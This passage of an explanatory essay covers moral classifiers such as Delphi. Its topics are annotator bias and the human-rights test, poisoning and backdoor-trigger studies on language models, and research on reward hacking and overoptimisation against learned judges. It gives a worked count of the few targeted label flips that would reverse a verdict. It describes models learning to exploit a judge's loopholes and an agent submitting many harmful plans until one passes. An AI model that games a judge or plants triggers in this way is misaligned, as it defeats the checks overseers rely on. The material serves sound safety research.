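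Delphi's team assigned some labels in the other datasets without a separate moral judgement. For Moral Stories, workers received a rule from Social Chemistry and wrote one action that followed it and one that broke it. The team labelled the first action good and the second bad. A prejudiced rule in Social Chemistry could therefore produce prejudiced examples in Moral Stories. For the offensive posts, the team labelled the act of posting as bad if annotators had found the post offensive or lewd, and as good otherwise, even if the post was dull or false.

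The choice of labels also affects what a model can learn. Jiang and colleagues put breaches of manners and moral wrongs in the same classes, because some psychologists argue that there is no coherent distinction between the two. Delphi can output "rude" for one act and "wrong" for another, but both count as negative.

### How disagreement disappears

People often disagree about moral questions, but Delphi gives one answer. Some of the disagreement is missing from the data because ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes its labels more reliable but leaves a model without guidance on those subjects, and Delphi still answers questions about them.

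Most rules in Social Chemistry were labelled by only one worker, so there were no other labels to merge with theirs. Jiang and colleagues count 365,000 sets of labels for the 292,000 rules. If every rule has at least one set, at most 73,000 rules have more than one, so at least three quarters carry a single worker's opinion.

Much of the disagreement that remains between similar examples then disappears from the model's verdicts. Suppose annotators called the act wrong in 70 of 100 near-identical cases and acceptable in the other 30. A model trained to make these labels as probable as possible does best by giving "wrong" a probability of 70%. But if it always outputs the more probable label, it will answer "wrong" every time. It would do the same if annotators had called the act acceptable in 49 of the cases.

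The team kept conflicting answers from different annotators in the training data for Delphi+, the retrained version of Delphi, but the demo still showed users one verdict.

### Topics with few examples

When a topic hardly appears in its training data, a model has to rely on similar cases and on whatever it learned in pretraining. This often works well. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 0.1% of the examples, roughly a thousand, and 93.2% when trained on all of them.

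These averages mostly describe common topics, because most of the test set covers them too. People who post on Reddit or write to *Dear Abby* rarely ask whether some benefit would justify genocide. Jiang and colleagues say the Norm Bank under-represented this kind of trade-off, which probably helps explain why Delphi approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". Annotators would almost certainly have labelled that case correctly if asked.

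Delphi's cultural errors have a similar pattern. It labeled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, although its moral training data did not specifically cover those customs. But it labeled the same greeting "okay" in Qatar, which Jiang and colleagues count as a mistake. It also labeled eating with the left hand "normal" in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. Delphi seems to have applied an American default there, regardless of the country named.

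These examples were selected, so we can't infer from them how often Delphi makes cultural mistakes. But they show that a correct answer about one country is weak evidence that the model will be right about another.

### The human-rights test

Jiang and colleagues measured one kind of bias by combining each of 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "women", "homeless people" and "people from North Korea". This produced 8,094 prompts, including "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everybody has all these rights and counted any contrary answer as a failure.

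Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105. The failure counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and the number of identities in each group.

| Group | Identities | Failures | Failure rate | Failures with "should" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 13 | 30 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Continent of origin | 8 | 9 | 3.0% | 0 |
| Country of origin | 67 | 46 | 1.8% | 4 |
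| Nationality | 19 | 7 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Race and ethnicity | 21 | 5 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Disability | 27 | 4 | 0.4% | 2 |
| All other groups | 58 | 4 | 0.2% | 1 |

Delphi was most biased against poor, homeless and lower-class people, and people from regions in conflict. It made no mistakes about gender or sexual orientation. It also denied some rights to rich and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention such advantages except to criticise them.

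The failure rate for any one group could be very different from the 1.3% average. Each identity appears in only 38 prompts, or 0.47% of the total, so a system that denied homeless people every right and made no other mistakes would have just over a third of Delphi's failure rate. The 6.1% rate for socio-economic status is also an average, over 13 identities that include middle-class people and US citizens. If all 30 failures concerned the six identities that Jiang and colleagues name in this group, the failure rate for those six would be 13%.

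The relevant failure rate depends on who will use Delphi. A shelter that used it to sort messages from homeless people would encounter its failures for that group every day, and its good record on gender would not make up for them.

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", failures fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They conclude that Delphi had learned to distinguish how the world is from how people want it to be. Some of the original prompts can be read as factual claims. Seven of the 38 describe abuses, such as "are arbitrarily arrested", and the expected answer is disagreement. Agreeing that people from some country are arbitrarily arrested may be a statement of fact rather than an endorsement.

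The 0.2% figure has a different weakness. With "should" added, the expected answer to every prompt is agreement, because even the prompts about abuse become statements such as "should not be tortured". A model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. Delphi probably didn't do this, because its training included many reversed rules that it had to reject. But a fair test would also have included prompts that deny people their rights, such as "poor people should not have the right to own property".

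Adding the word "should" removed about 90 of the 105 failures, so a user can make Delphi more or less likely to affirm a right by including or omitting that word. Retraining on corrected queries from the public reduced failures on the original wording to 0.7%.

### Whose outlook Delphi learned

The human-rights test compares Delphi with a fixed standard, whereas Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked whose moral outlook its answers resembled. They adapted three psychological questionnaires for the public demo and turned many of the statements into several prompts each to reduce the effect of any single odd wording.

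On the first questionnaire, Delphi gave most weight to personal rights and freedoms, less to religion and purity, and least to duties towards the community. On the second, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. The third measured two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Delphi fully endorsed treating everyone's welfare as equally important and rejected every proposal to harm someone for a greater good.

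Earlier surveys had found similar priorities among young, educated and liberal Americans. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who supplied at least some of Delphi's labels, tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to reflect the moral views of the people who labelled its data.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. None of Delphi's annotators took the questionnaires, and none of the datasets recorded their politics, so the comparison is between Delphi and surveys of other people with similar backgrounds. Delphi could also have learned some of these priorities from its pretraining text. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train the same base model on labels from a different population and give both versions the same questionnaires.

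Several of Delphi's answers to longer cases don't fit the profile. Fraser and colleagues tried five cases such as one in which a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People whose morality centres on personal freedom and harm tend not to condemn such acts, so the researchers expected Delphi to accept them, but it condemned all five. It also accepted diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five, though it had rejected every proposal of that kind on the questionnaire.

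Delphi also called 11 of 16 harmless oddities wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these oddities 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. The team's labelling scheme may be the cause. If "rude", "gross" and "wrong" all belong to the negative class, training does little to teach a model which strange acts are immoral.

Delphi's answer on abortion shows that annotators were not the only influence. An early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", but version 1.0.4, which Fraser and colleagues tested, answered "It's acceptable". The people who had labelled the Norm Bank had not changed, so the developers' updates presumably caused the reversal. Each answer leaves out the views of many Americans. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 59% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal.

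Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi lost the diversity of its annotators' views when the datasets averaged several labels into one. This can explain only a small part of the loss for Social Chemistry, where most rules had one set of labels and so there was usually nothing to average. A narrow group of annotators and a model that outputs only the most probable answer seem more likely causes. Collecting more labels for each case from the same 137 people would do little to fix either problem. Recruiting different people would help broaden the group, but pooling their opinions would still not settle what is right.

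### Why a few targeted changes can matter more than many errors

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. The training process treats planted labels the same way as honest ones. The placement of the altered labels matters much more than their total number.

Suppose a training set contains a million labels, of which 60 concern eating with the left hand in India, and all 60 correctly call it rude. If 1,000 labels are flipped at random, the expected number of flips among the 60 is 0.06 (60 × 1,000 / 1,000,000), and there is a 94% chance that none changes. Random errors would have to affect about half of the million labels before they were likely to reverse the majority on this topic.

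Someone who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip only 31. The topic then has 31 labels marking the act as acceptable and 29 marking it as rude. If the model follows the majority, its verdict changes, although only 0.0031% of the training labels are wrong. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen cases would probably include at most one about this topic, so overall accuracy would hardly change.

Topics on which honest people disagree are even easier to reverse. If the labels started at 40 to 20, flipping 11 of them would reverse the majority. In practice, the number needed could be higher or lower, because it also depends on how much the model draws on similar topics and on pretraining.

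Delphi's templates would have made this kind of attack easier, because they produced about five training examples from each Social Chemistry rule. Sixty examples might come from only 12 rules, and altering seven of those rules would change about 35 examples. One dishonest worker could have written seven bad rules if the right situations had come up, and most rules had no second set of labels to check the first against. Social Chemistry's extensive qualification process for workers would have reduced the risk, and there is no sign that anyone attempted such an attack.

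### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The attacker wants the model to behave normally the rest of the time, so that ordinary tests find nothing wrong.

Researchers used to measure such an attack as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

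The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models and 0.0035% for the smallest, but this difference had little effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues then tested other behaviours and another stage of training. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data.

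They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard ability tests as a model fine-tuned on clean data. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

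Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could help explain why the extra clean text they are trained on doesn't dilute the poison. That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed about the same when the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the amount of clean data. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, and even a million documents without it give the model no evidence that gibberish doesn't follow it.

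This suggests that planting a trigger differs from reversing a verdict on a whole topic. To reverse the verdict on left-handed eating, an attacker needs more planted labels as the number of honest examples grows, because the honest examples contradict the planted ones. Honest examples don't contradict a trigger in this way. More data on a topic should therefore protect the ordinary verdicts about it, but may do very little against a backdoor.

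### What the poisoning results imply for moral verdicts

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish, language switching and compliance with harmful requests, not moral verdicts. Compliance is the closest of these to a moral verdict, since a model that refuses to help with a crime is applying something like a moral standard. But a model could help with an act and still condemn it if asked.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned the training data of T5 models, the family from which Delphi was built. As few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat arbitrary phrases as negative. Delphi's labels are very similar in form to positive and negative labels, so a model that can learn "this phrase means negative" can probably also learn "this phrase means acceptable", although the number of examples needed might be different.

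Attackers can also corrupt a reward model by poisoning the human choices it learns from, as in a 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr that Souly and colleagues cite. The attacker may never interact with the final system, because the developers themselves will use the corrupted scores to train it.

It is much less certain how easily anyone could do this to a commercial model. Souly and colleagues trained models of at most 13 billion parameters from scratch, and did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full safety training that companies apply. Earlier studies disagree about whether they do. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. More complicated behaviours may also need more poisoned examples.

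Getting poisoned examples into pretraining data looks feasible, because developers collect much of the text from public websites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That is more than a thousand times the share that poisoned their largest models. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could try to infiltrate, but there is much less research on how practical that would be.

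## What happens when another system optimises against the judge

Clean training data does not protect a moral classifier from a system that searches for its mistakes. Suppose an AI agent proposes business plans and a classifier vetoes the harmful ones. In tests, the classifier wrongly approved only 2% of harmful plans, so a single harmful plan will almost certainly fail. But suppose the agent finds 100 harmful plans that are all more profitable than the best honest one, submits them all, and carries out any that passes. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one plan passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Cutting the error rate to 0.2% only raises the number of plans the agent needs for the same chance to about 1,000.

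The true figure could be lower or higher. If the 100 plans are minor variations on one scheme, the classifier may reject them all for the same reason. If the agent learns from each verdict which plans came close to approval, it will need fewer tries.

Training a system to win the classifier's approval also changes which cases the classifier judges. If the classifier had a quirk like the "on a sunny morning" one described earlier, a system that learned to put that phrase in every harmful plan would raise the error rate from 2% to 100%.

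A learned utility function is a model trained to score how good an outcome is. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argued that another neural network given the task of maximising that score has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in it. They compared these errors to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail, and concluded that developers should make learned reward functions robust to such attacks and regularly test them for loopholes. They also advised researchers not to concentrate on attacks that make only tiny changes, which matters here because an optimiser's changes to an output need not be small.

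### Early measurements with a "gold" model

Measuring overoptimisation is expensive when people have to judge the real quality of the outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the better output in each pair. They used these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

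They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
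- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of replies has moved from the original model's. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the benefit. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

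In best-of-n, where the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4 would make the gold score peak when the proxy chose from about 12 replies. The whole gain would be gone by about 1,400 replies. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from human choices without training a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses how far to let the model move given the number of comparisons used to train the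 proxy, a practical question that Gao's team left open.

The gold model limits this evidence because it is also a learned model. If both it and the proxy wrongly scored an output highly, the experiment counted that output as an improvement. Its labels were also more consistent than human labels. The experiment shows how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the model it imitates, but with real people the decline could start earlier or later.

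Random error in the proxy probably doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score, so optimisation helps less than it appears to but never lowers quality. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors have to be especially common or severe among the outputs it scores highest.

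### What the score leaves out

One source of such errors is a score that omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation feed whose total value is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The designers optimise only ad revenue and quality of engagement, which are easier to measure.

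Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimisation | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first 8 points of proxy score add 4 points of total value. The last 0.14 points cost 2 points of diversity and well-being.

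Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited. Their main condition is that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state of the world either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much is closed and bounded. When this condition holds, maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push total value down to any given level, however low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the feed example, diversity and well-being can't fall below zero, which limits the damage.

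A moral classifier judges a description, so its score leaves out whatever the description doesn't mention. If a classifier scores an agent's written plans, the agent could raise its score by shifting burdens onto people the plans don't mention.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when optimising an incomplete proxy helps. The proxy must cover the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. The system must not waste anything, so it may reduce an omitted attribute only to improve one in the proxy. It must also move slowly enough for a person to revise the proxy or stop the system. In the feed example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to pursue until all four reach 5, and then the person has to step in. Without the no-waste assumption, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately.

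### A target in slightly the wrong direction

Even a proxy that omits nothing can give the attributes the wrong weights. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why optimising such a proxy often helps before it harms. The paper represents a policy (a system's way of choosing actions) as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a region with flat walls. The true goal and the proxy each define a direction to move in, and the angle between these directions measures how much the goal and the proxy differ.

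Suppose you want to get as far north as possible, but your compass points 60° too far east. In an open field, every metre you walk in the compass's direction still takes you half a metre north. Then you reach a fence that runs 20° south of east. Each metre you walk along it takes you 0.64 metres in the compass's direction, so by the compass you're still making progress, but it also takes you 0.34 metres south.

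Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. If the compass is off by at most θ, you stop when a metre of walking gains less than sin θ metres in the compass direction. For 60°, the limit is 0.87 metres. The fence runs 50° away from the compass direction, so a metre along it gains only 0.64 metres, and you should stop when you reach it. True north could be 60° to the other side of the compass direction, which would put it 110° from your path along the fence. Since that is more than 90°, following the fence would take you away from your goal.

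This caution can mean stopping too early. If the compass had been wrong by 60° in the other direction, the fence would have led almost straight towards true north, and stopping would have been a mistake. In the team's experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

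Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. These used small mazes and other simple decision problems with randomly generated rewards, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often moral classifiers would fail. The experiments do show that a flawed target can often be fully optimised without this rise and fall in true reward.

### When improvement is guaranteed

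The angle between a learned judge's score and the true goal is hard to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses something closer to an ordinary accuracy test. It starts from a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

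In one of the paper's simulations, a program controls some of the cars on a road. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. With normal human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the program optimises for average speed, its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

Their Theorem 5.1 gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

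(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π, π_base | The optimised policy and the base policy |
| R, R̃ | The true reward and the proxy |
| J(π, R) | The average reward R that π earns, with later steps counting for less |
| σ_R, σ_R̃ | The standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy |
| r | The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy |
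| χ² | The distance between the policies: the average, over everything π does, of (how often π does it ÷ how often π_base does it) − 1 |

The left side is the improvement in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The bracket on the right contains the improvement in the proxy minus a penalty for distance. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything π might do.

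The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it under the base policy. When both rewards have a variance of 1, the leftover part has a variance of 1 − r². Moving a distance of χ² from the base policy can raise the leftover part's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy improvement beyond that must come from the part that follows the true reward.

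Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are acceptable, and a judge that approves or rejects them is right 90% of the time about both acceptable and unacceptable replies. The correlation is then 0.8, and the judge approves half of the replies. If the developers discard the rejected replies, the approval rate rises from 50% to 100%, or one standard deviation. Each approved reply becomes twice as common, so χ² is 1 and the penalty is √(0.36 × 1) = 0.6. The guaranteed improvement is (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations, so at least 75% of the remaining replies are acceptable, compared with an actual figure of 90%.

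Now suppose training makes the chatbot produce only one kind of approved reply, which used to make up 1% of its output. The approval rate is again 100%, but χ² is 99 and the penalty is about 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing. That kind of reply could come from the 5% of original replies that were unacceptable but approved by the judge, in which case every reply would be unacceptable.

The next table applies the theorem to best-of-n sampling, assuming the judge's scores are normally distributed. The last three columns show the minimum change in true reward, in standard deviations, for three values of r.

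| Replies to choose from | χ² | Proxy gain | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 1.77 | −0.65 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 49.25 | 2.51 | −5.18 | −2.13 | 0.33 |

With a correlation of 0.6, improvement is guaranteed when choosing from 4 replies but not from 16. A better judge allows a longer search, but the guarantee still weakens eventually. A lemma by Laidlaw and colleagues shows that the most the theorem can guarantee at a given distance increases with r. This contradicts their statement that the bound decreases as r rises, which the factor 1/r might seem to support.

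A negative number in the table means that the theorem does not rule out harm, not that it predicts harm. If the judge's errors were only normally distributed noise, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 replies with r = 0.8 would still improve true reward by about 2 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so the theorem cannot always guarantee an improvement.

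They turned the theorem into a training method that subtracts a distance penalty from the proxy reward. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of their test environments.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
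| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

In all four, optimising the proxy alone led to a worse result than no optimisation, and adding the penalty turned the loss into a gain. But the researchers tried several strengths of penalty and reported the one that did best on the true reward. Developers who can't measure the true reward would have to guess which strength to use.

For the chatbot, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train directly on it because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. This is a good reason for caution about every experiment that uses a gold model.

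The effect of the penalty also depends on what it measures. Chatbot developers usually penalise changes in what the model does at each step. In the insulin simulation, slightly smaller doses at each step eventually led to very different glucose levels, so Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise changes in the situations the system reaches. The two approaches are equivalent for single replies but not for agents that take many steps.

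### Preparing for the worst proxy error

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If P is the proxy improvement in standard deviations, the minimum true improvement is:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The new formula is positive in exactly the same cases as the bound in Theorem 5.1, when P is greater than √((1 − r²) × χ²), so it doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. But it gives a more accurate minimum, which changes the system's training objective. For the developers who discard rejected replies, the minimum rises from 0.5 standard deviations to the actual improvement of 0.8.

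In five environments, the new method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's and remained competitive on true reward. The better worst-case results aren't surprising, because the method optimises worst-case reward. Part of the advantage also came from more thorough estimates of distance, since Laidlaw's method improved when Liu, Sun and Zheng gave it equally thorough ones.

There is still no principled way to choose r, so the team tried several values and settled on ones from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. The theory also doesn't limit how bad an action could be if the base policy never took it. When trained policies took such actions, the researchers left those runs out of the worst-case scores and reported how often this happened.

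### Judges in current training

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in training when no simple rule can check an answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's flaws a model learns to exploit. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:".

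The prediction was based on "exposure", which is how often the model produces a type of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that always works but appears in only 0.1% of answers is rewarded about once every four steps. The model exploited some trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

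The more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while another with 93.3% accuracy accepted it on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the first judge in all three runs and the second in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, because the training method compares eight answers to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the others. An accepted answer gets a boost of about 2.5 units if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A trick therefore earns the largest reward on problems that the model rarely solves honestly. Training on moral verdicts could have the same problem with requests that are hard to answer acceptably.

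Lyu and colleagues planted the tricks in the model's earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one, and the runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The tricks that took hold had each been rewarded at least 234 times first. At the original model's rate, this would take more than 8,000 steps even if the judge accepted every trick, although early rewards would speed the process up. A flaw that does no harm in a short run can therefore become dangerous if training continues for longer.

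Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with judges that don't reason. With reasoning judges, scores from a separate and much larger gold judge rose throughout training, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The faster rise might mean that the trained models had learned to write better answers, or that they had found a style that both judges score highly. People would have to read the answers to tell which.

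An optimiser can exploit a judge by rewriting a system's instructions, without retraining a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote another system's instructions, and a judge scored the explanations that system produced. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program settled on instructions that wrapped every explanation in stock phrases full of them. The phrases raised the score without adding meaning. The researchers had also tuned the judge on a small set of examples, where it matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

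None of these experiments used a moral classifier, but the last one is worrying for moral judgement in particular, because a system could learn to fill its explanations with words like "respect" and "consent" without changing what it does.

### Small changes and unlimited search

The theory and experiments suggest that a flawed moral score can safely guide small changes but is a poor target for unlimited search. Choosing the highest-scoring of four replies can make any particular reply at most four times as likely. If a harmful reply that fools the judge had a probability of one in a million, this raises it to at most four in a million. Long training by reinforcement learning has no such limit and could make the same reply almost certain.

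This conclusion depends on the base system already being acceptable, because the guarantees only compare the new policy with the old one. If a chatbot often gives cruel advice, an improved version may still do so.

The judge must also agree with the true goal on the base system's own outputs, and someone has to measure that agreement. For moral verdicts, the measurement usually relies on human labels, so it misses any error the labellers share with the judge. If users can choose the inputs, the agreement measured on ordinary requests may not hold for the inputs they choose.

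The total change across all rounds of training must stay small, as well as the change in each round. Ten rounds that each double the probability of a reply can make that reply 1,024 times as likely. Remeasuring the judge's accuracy after each round would help, because each new version of the system produces a different mix of outputs.

Finally, the theorems guarantee an improvement in average reward, but rare disasters can still become more common. A developer who would not accept an increase from one disaster per million replies to four needs a separate limit on disasters.

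## Tasks in which flawed moral classifiers have helped

The language model RoBERTa-large is poor at moral judgement, scoring 63.4% on the hard test of commonsense morality. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used it to discourage immoral actions by a program that plays text adventures. The program's immoral behaviour fell by 39%, with almost no loss of progress in the games. How much a classifier's mistakes matter depends on its inputs, what its output changes, and what would have happened without it.

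### A conscience for a game-playing program

Jiminy Cricket is a set of 25 text adventures, mostly from the 1980s, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "take watch". The games award points for progress, whether or not the player behaves well. In one game, the player earns points by squeezing a lizard to death. In expert players' solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

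To measure behaviour, a team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and labelling every morally significant event. Harm to others scores 1 for something like trespassing, 2 for theft and 3 for murder. A program's immorality score is its total over one attempt of up to 100 commands.

Hendrycks and colleagues started from an existing program, CALM, which chooses each command in two steps. A language model proposes a list of commands that fit the scene, and a second network gives each one a value Q, an estimate of the game points that will follow. CALM then picks a command at random, with probability proportional to e^Q, so it favours high values. The researchers added one rule:

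Q′ = Q − 10 if the classifier's immorality score is above 0.39; otherwise Q′ = Q

The classifier was trained on the ETHICS dataset. It received only the command, rewritten as a sentence such as "I take watch", with no description of the scene.

Subtracting 10 makes a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, which effectively bans it as long as there is an alternative. If the classifier flags every command on the list, they all lose 10 and their probabilities stay the same, so the program can still choose one even when the flags are false alarms.

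| Conscience | Immorality | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| The games' own moral labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier closed 41% of the gap between an agent with no conscience and one with perfect labels. The reduction in immorality is 64% in the paper's text but 39% in its results table, and the number of games that improved is 23 of 25 in the text but 22 in the table. Just over half of the total reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter.

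The small loss of progress is less impressive than it looks, because every program earned less than 4% of the points. The expert solutions earn all the points and include few unnecessary immoral acts, but their immorality score is still 14.12. Some puzzles therefore seem to require immoral acts, and a conscience might reduce progress more in a program good enough to reach those puzzles.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.39 so that the classifier would wrongly flag 10% of acceptable commands. They measured this with the games' own moral labels, so a developer without such labels might do a little worse. On the same commands, the classifier's AUROC was 72.5%, which means that it gives a random immoral command a worse score than a random acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that gets more than a quarter of such pairs wrong is too unreliable to give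 people moral instruction, but it can still push a program towards the better option more often than not.

The results also depended on how the program used the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues tried subtracting an amount proportional to the score, with no threshold, so small, meaningless differences between scores affected every choice. Immorality was 2.42, and the program earned only 3.08% of the points. Taking half a point off the program's reward after each flagged action worked better, with immorality at 2.15, but not as well as the ban. Even with perfect labels, the same penalty left immorality at 1.26.

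Another classifier, trained on the part of ETHICS that ranks situations by how pleasant they are, had a higher overall immorality score than the commonsense classifier, at 2.44. But its score for acts of the highest severity was lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.054. A developer who cares mainly about preventing murder might reasonably prefer it.

### Using the classifier at different stages

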